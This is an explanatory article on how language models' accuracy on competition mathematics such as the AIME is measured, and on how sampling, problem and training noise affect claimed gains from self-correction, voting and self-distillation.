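# The reliability of language models' mathematical reasoning, and what self-correction, voting and self-distillation do to error rates on competition benchmarks

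## Competition problems, reasoning chains and how answers are scored

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It does much better at mathematics when it writes out its working, called a chain of thought or simply a chain, before giving an answer. Since 2024 developers have also trained reasoning models, which write very long chains. The best of these now solve nearly every problem on school competitions that are too hard for most strong students. They still make mistakes, and a model that solves a problem at one attempt may fail it at the next. To lower the error rate, the model can revise a chain, a program can count votes among many chains, or developers can train the model further on its own output. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from a few competitions with short answers, above all the American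 Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

### The examinations

The AIME is the second stage in the school competitions of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Students first sit the multiple-choice AMC 10 or AMC 12, and the MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers to the AIME. An AIME paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II. AIME II is for students who cannot make the date of AIME I, and nobody may sit both.

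A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and there are no marks for working. Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* describes guessing as almost futile, since a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The median student has historically got four to six questions right, according to *AIME*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. The questions get harder as the exam goes on. The research group Epoch AI rates the first three at 2 and the last two at 6 on a ten-point scale of competition difficulty. The best scorers move on to the national olympiad, where graders read their full proofs.

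People who test models usually combine a year's two AIME exams into one set of 30 problems. The answers are convenient to grade because they are whole numbers, which a program can compare with the correct ones. But a reasoning chain with a faulty argument gets full credit if its final answer happens to be correct.

Three other tests are often reported alongside the AIME. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a harder, student-run contest whose answers may be fractions or roots as well as whole numbers. AMC sets take problems from the AIME's qualifying exams and usually require the number itself instead of a choice among five. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection of school competition questions, and is the easiest for current models. There are also imitations of the AIME, such as Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, which draws on an unofficial exam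 in the same format written by students in an olympiad training programme.

### How a model writes a chain

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the problem and whatever it has written so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and draws one token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text, runs the model again, and goes on until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The number T is the temperature. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches 0 the software takes the most probable token nearly every time. The Chinese developer Z.ai gives typical settings in its 2026 model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*: temperature 1, a filter that drops the least likely tokens (those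 outside the top 95% of probability), and room for up to 163,840 tokens per answer.

Since each draw is random and each token changes the probabilities of all later ones, two chains for the same problem soon diverge. An HMMT problem can serve as an example: find the sum of the positive divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, uses this problem as an illustration. The answer is a whole number below 1000, so the problem could pass for an early AIME question. A correct chain might run as follows.

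> 9! = 2⁷ · 3⁴ · 5 · 7. A divisor ending in 1 is not a multiple of 2 or 5, so it has the form 3ᵃ · 7ᵇ, with a from 0 to 4 and b equal to 0 or 1. For b = 0 this gives 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. For b = 1 it gives 7, 21, 63, 189 and 567. The ones ending in 1 are 1, 81 and 21, and their sum is 103.

Now suppose that in another draw the third sentence is "what remains is a power of 3". Even if the rest of the chain is sound, it will arrive at 1 + 81 = 82. The software never deletes a token, so the model can recover only by writing more, for instance by noting that 7 also divides 9! and redoing the list. Reasoning models produce a lot of this kind of text, which researchers call reflection.

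Longer chains go with higher scores. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns long chains on or off, and Vals AI ran several of them both ways, eight times each on the 60 problems of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.42% with thinking on, using about 17,700 tokens per problem, and 76.88% with it off, using about 1,300. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.25% with thinking on and 38.54% with it off. A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, scoring 51.46% with thinking on and 49.79% with it off, but it wrote around 17,000 tokens per problem either way, so turning thinking off had not shortened its output. This fits the view that scores rise because of the written working rather than the setting itself.

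### From a chain to a mark

The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. A program extracts the contents of the frame and compares them with the official answer. In the example, it would give a point for 103 and none for 82, ignoring the rest of the chain. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a public scoring program, works this way. If an output contains no answer, for example because the model reached its length limit before finishing, it counts as wrong.

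Scoring HMMT answers takes more care, because a model may write the right fraction or root in a form the answer key does not use. Balunović and colleagues built a parser that converts the answer into an algebraic expression and tests whether it equals the official one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards the same project later added. If an answer had the wrong format, the program asked the model to restate it. A second language model also compared the answer with the key, and people reviewed every case where it disagreed with the parser, which happened for fewer than 1% of answers. In August 2026 the project switched to using a language model for the whole comparison.

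Careful marking therefore produces few errors, and scores depend a good deal more on the wording of the prompt and the way the software runs the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answers in a box, however detailed the instructions, so Dekoninck and colleagues introduced the follow-up request. They traced a low score for Gemini 3 Flash to the phrase "think step by step", which made the model stop reasoning too early. (Vals AI's prompt contains nearly the same phrase, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.63% with it, so the effect is unlikely to be general.) *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without it, scores on the centre's mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the whole spread among the leading models.

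The gap between two evaluators' results can be even larger. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano scores 88.75% on AIME at Vals AI and 40.0% at Inspect Evals. The first figure averages eight runs on the 2024 and 2025 papers, where a run is one pass through the test with one chain per problem. The second is for the 2026 papers and has a standard error of 9.1 points, about what a single run of 30 problems would give. A different setting for how long the model reasons is the likelier cause of the difference of nearly 49 points, which seems too large to be explained by chance or a harder year. An AIME percentage depends on the prompt, settings and length limit as well as the model.

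### How training shapes the chains

Developers mainly use two kinds of training to make a general language model good at reasoning chains. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect worked solutions and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. The solutions may come from people or from a stronger model. Dekoninck and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.6-35B answer almost 6,000 research-level questions and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B on the responses. The small model gained 2.8 percentage points on final-answer questions from recent research papers, and its chains became much shorter.

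Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, only a way to check answers. The model writes its own chains, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring chains more probable. The most common version in work on mathematics is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the model samples a group of chains. A chain gets reward r = 1 if its final answer is correct and r = 0 if not, and the method then compares it with the rest of its group:

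A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight chains for the divisor problem end in the correct answer, 103, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct chain gets A ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct chains more probable and every token in the wrong chains less probable, in proportion to the size of A, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model. If all eight chains are right, or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The reward doesn't depend on the steps, so a careless sentence in a chain that ends in 103 gets the same A as the sentence that solved the problem.

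### Revising, voting and training on one's own output

Suppose a trained model answers 82 to the divisor problem, and we then show it its own chain and ask it to check the work without telling it that 82 is wrong. This is called intrinsic self-correction, and its success depends on whether the model spots the missing factor 7 on a second look. A model that had correctly answered 103 might also change its answer to a wrong one.

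Self-consistency samples several reasoning chains for the same problem and takes the most common final answer, without revising any of the chains. If five chains end in 103, 82, 103, 103 and 21, the method returns 103, and the stray errors don't affect the result. Sampling five chains takes five times as much computation as sampling one, and the method fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

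Self-correction and voting leave the model's weights unchanged, so they have to be run again for every new problem. Training the model on its own output changes the weights once, and afterwards a single chain should be more reliable. The simplest way is to treat the winner of a vote as if it were the official answer. In self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as teacher, usually with extra material in its context such as a reference solution, and the model learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that material. The reference solution is privileged information from outside the model. Voting and unaided self-correction add no such information, so a fair comparison of the methods has to account for this difference.

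### Where scores stand in late 2026

Leading models now answer almost every AIME problem correctly. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. When the company last updated its table, in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark, both at 96.88%. Those figures cover the 2024 and 2025 papers, which may have been in the models' training data. Scores on the newer 2026 papers are just as high. Z.ai's model card of June 2026 lists the following percentages.

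| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.3 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | – | 84.4 |

The card does not give the number of runs, but Z.ai must have averaged several, because scores on a single run of 30 problems move in steps of 3.3 points and cannot come to 99.2%. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced the AIME result, which answers some of the suspicion raised by a developer's model leading the developer's own table. On the 30-problem mock AIME, CAISI measured five leading models at 97.1% to 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues report 97% for GPT-5.5 on both the AIME and HMMT. GLM-5.2 is first in the AIME column but only fifth in the HMMT column, which suggests that the AIME can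 now do little to rank the best models.

Scores rose quickly. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 that doesn't use long chains, scores under 14% on Vals AI's table. In 2025, Balunović and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times per problem and measured 95.0% on that year's AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human entrants. Dekoninck and colleagues have since stopped using both contests and test newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions from recent research papers. They consider the old contests still useful mainly for testing smaller models and measuring what a new method adds.

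Most studies of revision, voting and self-distillation use open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. These models have between one billion and a few tens of billions of weights and typically score between 15% and 75% on the AIME before the method is applied. Researchers use them because of cost, access to the weights, and the greater chance of detecting an improvement. A model at 98% gets an average of 0.6 problems wrong in a run of 30, so a method that halved its errors would gain 0.3 of a problem. For a model at 50%, the same halving would gain 7.5 problems. However, an experiment on a small model does not show whether a model at 98% would benefit in the same proportion.

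## What a pass rate measures and how much it varies

A score of 50% on the AIME is an estimate from a limited number of randomly sampled reasoning chains on 30 particular problems. Other chains or another exam would have given a different score. Many of the gains reported for new methods are only a few percentage points, so it matters whether chance alone could have produced them.

### Measures based on one chain or several

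With its settings fixed, a model has some probability p_i of ending a chain for problem i with the correct answer. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities over the n problems of a test:

pass@1 = (1/n) Σ p_i

Nobody can observe the probabilities directly. Evaluators sample k chains for each problem, count the correct ones, c_i, and report

avg@k = (1/n) Σ c_i / k

A single run gives avg@1. The expected value of avg@k is pass@1 for any k, and a larger k only reduces the variance of the estimate. Many papers report avg@k as pass@1.

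Pass@k gives credit for a problem if at least one of k chains is right:

pass@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Pass@k is the score a model would get if someone who recognises the correct answer chose from its k answers, so it is a ceiling for any method that has to choose unaided, such as the vote behind maj@k. Suppose a model solves 15 of 30 problems with probability 0.9 and the other 15 with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is about 78%. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.5 has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

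The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed share of correct chains in place of p_i, but this gives results that are too low on average. An unbiased estimate uses N chains per problem, with N at least as large as k. If c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k chains picked at random from the N are all wrong. For the divisor problem, take the group in which two of eight chains ended in 103. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79, whereas substituting 2/8 for the probability gives 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68. When N equals k, the estimate is simply 1 if any chain is correct and 0 if none is, so a single lucky chain can change it completely.

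### Three sources of variation

Sampling noise comes from the random draw of chains, and problem noise from the choice of these 30 problems rather than 30 others of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, which makes it possible to add the two up:

variance of avg@k = [average of p_i(1 − p_i)] / (nk) + [variance of p_i] / n

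Only the sampling term depends on the number of chains, k. In the example with 15 easy and 15 hard problems, p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.09 for every problem, and the variance of the p_i across problems is 0.16. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are as follows.

| | One chain per problem | Eight chains | Unlimited chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Problem noise | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
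| Both together | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the other two because variances add, not standard deviations. Eight times the computation lowers the total standard deviation only from 9.1 to 7.6 points. Extra sampling helps somewhat more when the problems are less sharply divided into easy and hard. Miller works out a case where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, a second chain per problem cuts the total variance by a third and four chains halve it, but no number of chains removes more than two thirds.

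Anyone who takes a score as a sign of general ability at competition problems has to include problem noise, but it is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know how a model does on the 2025 papers. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models five times each on AIME papers from 1983 to 2025 and found that scores varied widely from year to year. Most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 papers. Contamination might explain part of the drop in 2025, since the older problems had been public for longer, but it can hardly explain the drop in 1994.

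A third source is training noise, which arises when a method changes the model's weights. If researchers repeat the training with another random seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator), the model sees the training problems in a different order, and in reinforcement learning it also learns from different chains. This produces a different model with its own pass@1. Sampling more chains from one trained model or adding test problems doesn't reduce this noise. Researchers have to train several times, which takes a lot of computing. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to judge each step of its reasoning as it writes. The full training took about five days on 16 processors, so they ran it with only one seed.

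Miller advises against setting the temperature close to 0 to remove sampling noise. If doing so turned every 0.9 in the example into 1 and every 0.1 into 0, the sampling noise would disappear, but the variance between problems would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. The total variance would be the same as for a single run before the change, and extra chains could no longer reduce it. A lower temperature can also change the average score.

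### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model has the same probabilities as the first, and eight chains per problem are sampled from each. If the models were tested on different exams, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 10.7 points. On the same exam, the noise from the choice of problems cancels, leaving a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is √2 times the 1.9 in the table. The models would then score at least 3 points apart about 27% of the time, so a 3-point gain is weak evidence that one model is better. A 3-point difference would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 26 chains per problem. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain would require about 53.

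Problem noise cancels completely only if each problem is equally hard for both models. Suppose a new method raises the pass rate on three of the hard problems from 0.1 to 0.4 and doesn't change the rest. The gain is 3 points, but another exam might contain one such problem or six, which adds a standard error of 1.6 points that more sampling cannot remove. If the method instead raised all 15 hard problems from 0.1 to 0.16, the gain would still be 3 points, but the problem noise would be only about 0.5 points.

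Evaluators do not need to know the probabilities to take account of this. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem, d_i, and computing

standard error = (standard deviation of the d_i) / √n

The d_i vary both because the chains are sampled at random and because the method's effect differs from problem to problem. Pairing by problem lowers the variance by 2·Cov(p_A, p_B)/n compared with treating the two scores as unrelated, where p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities of solving the same problem. This only requires keeping the results for each problem instead of just the total.

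Pooling several exams reduces both sampling noise and problem noise. Pooling four 30-problem exams with the same mix of difficulty halves every standard error in the example, so with eight chains per problem the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a 3-point gain is 2.2 standard errors. Running the same total number of chains on one exam, 32 per problem, would reduce the sampling noise just as much but leave the problem noise unchanged. However, pooling usually brings in older exams, which are more likely to have been in the training data.

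Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In a worked example, Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and no sampling noise, requires 969 questions. The correct number is 727, because the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models' scores gives a variance of 1/12, not 1/9. Even with this correction, a 30-question exam could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points.

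That calculation suits two unrelated models better than a model and its retrained version, which mostly succeed and fail on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. After pairing by question, the noise from sampling was usually larger than the noise from the choice of problems. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Wang estimates that a comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can detect a difference of about 11 points without pairing or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both. Sampling extra chains therefore helps much more in testing whether a modified model beats the original than in estimating a single model's general ability.

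### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose to replace pass@k and avg@k with a Bayesian estimate. This method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p_i is before sampling, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the estimate for a problem with c correct chains out of N is

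m = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

and the standard deviation of the exam score is

σ = (1/n) √[Σ m_i(1 − m_i) / (N + 3)]

Two correct chains out of eight give m = 0.30 instead of 0.25. Averaged over the exam, these estimates rank models exactly as avg@N does. Their advantage is that they give a sensible margin of error when there are few data. If a model answers all 30 problems correctly in all eight runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but σ is still 1.7 points. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

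One study sampled 80 solutions per problem from each of 11 models on HMMT, BrUMO (a similar contest) and two years of the AIME, and counted how many solutions per problem it took for the ranking of models to settle into its final order. Ranking by the Bayesian estimate took an average of 44 for HMMT and 27 for BrUMO. Ranking by pass@k took about 70 and 49, and on the AIME it often never settled. The comparison somewhat favours averages, because the final order was itself a ranking by average, but it still shows how unstable pass@k is on small exams.

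The uniform prior pulls every estimate towards 50%, which is a disadvantage near the top of the scale. A model that averages 98% over eight runs gets an estimate of 88%. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it would overstate how often a leading model fails. The intervals cover only sampling noise, so they describe a model's performance only on these particular problems.

### How much real models vary

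Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much the scores of small open models vary between runs. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, with different sampling seeds, on AIME 2024, a 40-problem AMC set and MATH-500. They found a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest values on AIME and AMC.

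The upper end of that range is doubtful for the AIME. With 30 problems and independent chains, the standard deviation of a run cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, whatever the model's chance of solving each problem. The AIME standard deviations in the paper's main results table are at most 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7. Fifteen points is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on exams of this size. For the model in the example, ten runs would still leave a standard error of 2.4 points on a difference, so ten is a minimum and would not be enough to settle a dispute over 3 points.

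Larger models vary about as much. Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft ran several models 50 times on AIME 2025. They report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, scored between 30% and 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 70% and 100%. These ranges come with smoothed curves and are probably a little wider than the spread of the actual runs, since the 70-billion model's standard deviation was 5.8 points and 50 runs would normally span about 26. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points from one set of five to the next. With a standard deviation of 5.8, a 5-point gap between such averages is ordinary, but a 10-point gap should be rare.

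The 50 runs are enough to establish a large gain. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 63.1% on AIME 2025, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a short additional phase of reinforcement learning, averaged 78.0%. The difference of 14.9 points is more than 13 times its standard error from sampling. On AIME 2024 the gain was 6.7 points. That exam is a poorer test because each model had only five runs and because the team had used AIME 2024 scores to choose which version of the model to keep. Picking the best of several noisy results favours a version that was lucky on that exam.

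Xu and colleagues measured the noise in their own result by sampling 128 chains per problem on AIME 2024 and splitting them into 16 groups of eight. They call the groups seeds, but all the chains came from one trained model. Avg@8 was 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the groups, close to the 1.9 in the example. Pass@8 was 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, nearly three times as large. In the paper's main results, pass@8 was 63.3% when the model wrote only its reasoning and 56.7% when it also wrote its judgements, while the average score was 27.9% in both cases. Pass@8 could easily differ by that much between two draws from the same distribution.

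Other kinds of reasoning tasks show similar instability. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times on six tasks, including number puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnet writing, but no competition exam. It compared 12 models under simple prompting, and ten prompting strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored its rival in 88%. Someone who tried the top two strategies once each would have had up to a 23% chance of not seeing the better one ahead.

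Runs still disagreed at temperature 0, and the spread was about as wide as at 0.7. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the providers' servers, for example the way they group requests, and random choices within the strategies may be responsible. Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average scores without narrowing the spread, and more reasoning effort raised the cost without reliably improving quality. In Game of 24, a number puzzle, some strategies have the model rate its partial solutions, and replacing those ratings with exact ones did make the results better and more consistent. Surprisingly, self-consistency had the highest run-to-run noise of the ten strategies, perhaps partly because some of the tasks, such as writing a sonnet, have no short answer to vote on.

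The same study divided the variation in individual scores among possible causes. Differences between whole runs explained about 1% of it, and about a quarter remained unexplained after accounting for the task, the question, the system and the number of tokens. This is roughly what we would expect if chance affects each question separately, so that a run is seldom good or bad as a whole. It also supports the formula above, which assumes independent chains.

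Sampling noise shrinks as a score approaches 100%, because p(1 − p) becomes small. For a model that scores 98%, the standard deviation from sampling on one run of the AIME is at most 2.6 points. Vals AI runs each model eight times on 60 problems, which reduces the standard error of the difference between its top two models to about 1 point. Those models are only 1.25 points apart, so even with 480 chains each, their order could be due to chance.

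### Settings, token limits and answer keys

Averaging more runs does not correct for differences in how two models were tested. Developers of the open models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed had used from one to 64 chains per problem, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. In their own tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing the filter that drops unlikely tokens changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematical instruction and their usual chat format, and lost accuracy without that format.

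Hardware had a large effect on scores. With the same settings, OpenRS-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill differed by up to 6. Small rounding differences between processors can change one token, which can change the rest of the chain of reasoning. Chance accounts for part of the spread, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines. It is safest to run the original and the modified model on the same hardware with the same software.

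Token limits are a more systematic problem, because unfinished chains of reasoning count as wrong, which penalises models that write long ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores on all three of their tests. They also found that long chains, especially those above 10,000 tokens, were wrong more often even when they finished, so some of the chains that a limit cuts off would have been wrong anyway.

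The work on stepwise judgements shows how a token limit can affect the size of a measured gain. Xu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens of reasoning and measured 17.5% on AIME 2024 for their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 27.9% after training. This gain of 10.4 points is well beyond sampling noise. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the same starting model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and about a fifth of the starting model's outputs on Xu and colleagues' five tests ran over the lower limit. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 8,192 tokens, which is useful, rather than from learning to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. The two teams' other settings may also have differed, so confirming this would require testing both the starting and trained models at the higher limit.

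Errors in the answer key also lower scores. If one of 30 answers in the key is wrong, a model that solves every problem scores only 96.7% and appears to fail the same problem consistently. Leading models' scores of 98% and above on AIME 2026 practically rule out such an error there. On a harder test, where no model scores near 100%, a low score could be due to errors by the model or in the key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong and models never happen to match them, true scores of 60% and 66% appear as 57% and 62.7%. More runs would make these figures more precise but wouldn't correct them. A useful check is to have people rework the problems on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

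Using a language model to grade answers can add further variation. Potatmitis and colleagues graded one of their six tasks with o3-mini, and they note that some of the noise they attribute to the tested systems may come from the grader. This is mainly a concern for tests with longer answers than the AIME's.

### Which published gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other teams had released as improvements on existing ones. They used the same software and type of hardware throughout, chose suitable settings for each model, and ran each AIME ten times. The table shows a selection of the results, with average scores in percent and the standard deviation of a single run.

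| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | reinforcement learning | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | starting model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
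| Oat-Zero-7B | reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting model | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | fine-tuning on R1's chains | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning chains from its large model R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues judge only DeepScaleR a clear success across tests among the attempts to improve it further by reinforcement learning. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain in new runs.

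This verdict is somewhat strict, because the figures after the ± show how much single runs vary, and the standard error of a ten-run average is about a third as large. STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, which would pass the usual significance threshold if it were the only comparison. Its gain on AIME 2025 is 1.7 points, well within the noise. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both exams, more than three standard errors each time.

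The models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B show even more clearly why a second exam matters. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points on AIME 2024, more than sampling noise would explain, but essentially nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. That could happen if developers chose settings or model versions by their AIME 2024 scores, though contamination is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning sometimes raised scores on both exams, however. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, scored 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 3.3% and 0% for its starting model.

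Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning chains improved scores on both exams. OpenThinker-7B gained about 18 points on each, and its successor OpenThinker2 reached 53.0% and 41.0%. These models learned from a much larger model's reasoning, so the result does not show that fine-tuning is the better method for a model that must improve without such a teacher.

The study's pass@k results suggest that the two kinds of training may work differently. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points at pass@1 but by only 0.2 at pass@10. It seems to have become more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve within ten attempts. S1.1-7B, fine-tuned on R1's chains, gained 5.7 points at pass@1 and 13.5 at pass@10, which suggests that training made more problems solvable. The pattern was weaker on AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR gained 4.4 points at pass@1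 and 2.2 at pass@10. Pass@10 is noisy, so these figures are suggestive at best. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no general loss of variety in the chains after training.

### What a reported gain must state

A reader can judge a claimed improvement only if the researchers state:

- the measure (avg@k, pass@k or maj@k), the number of chains per problem and the number of problems;
- the difference between the two models paired by problem, with its standard error;
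- how many times they repeated the training with different seeds, if the method changes the weights;
- the temperature, prompt, software, hardware and token limit for both models, and how many chains hit the limit;
- how they checked the answers and the key;
- whether the exam is newer than the training data, and whether they used its scores to choose settings or a version of the model.

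## Why derivations go wrong on competition problems

A model that scores 50% on the AIME ends half of its chains in a wrong answer. One popular explanation is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a solution takes t steps and each step is right with probability p. If steps fail independently and equally often, and the model never repairs an error, then

P(correct) = p^t

If each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct and every step must be correct, a 50-step solution succeeds about 61% of the time and a 200-step solution about 13%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) attributes similar assumptions to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who declared autoregressive language models "doomed" on a slide in a 2023 talk.

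If the model catches a share r of its errors, each step does lasting damage with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

P(correct) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^t

Repairing half of the errors raises the success rate of the 50-step solution from 61% to 78%. It also doubles the length at which the chance of success falls to 50%, from about 69 steps to 138.

The argument fails badly when we apply it to tokens. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.88% at Vals AI using about 1,300 tokens per problem, which would correspond to one fatal error per 4,900 tokens. At that rate, its chains with thinking on, which were nearly 14 times as long, would have succeeded about 3% of the time, but they actually succeeded 95% of the time. At least one of the premises must therefore be far from true for reasoning models.

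### Steps do not fail equally often or independently

Most steps in a derivation are routine. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that reliability depends on a few decisive points rather than on every token. If 47 of the 50 steps never fail and the other three are each right with probability 0.85, the success rate is again 61%. Adding a hundred routine steps that never fail would not lower it.

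Errors may also cluster in certain chains. If half of a model's 50-step chains never fail and the other half fail at 2% of their steps, the average step is still 99% reliable, but 68% of the chains succeed, compared with 61% when every step has the same 1% chance of failing.

A third possibility is that steps become less reliable as the chain goes on, which would make long chains fail more often than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a whole-number value between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and had the model add its value to a running total. They ran 100 samples on open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, without letting the models write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B,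 completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

Accuracy on individual turns fell too, even though the scoring didn't penalise a model for carrying forward a wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

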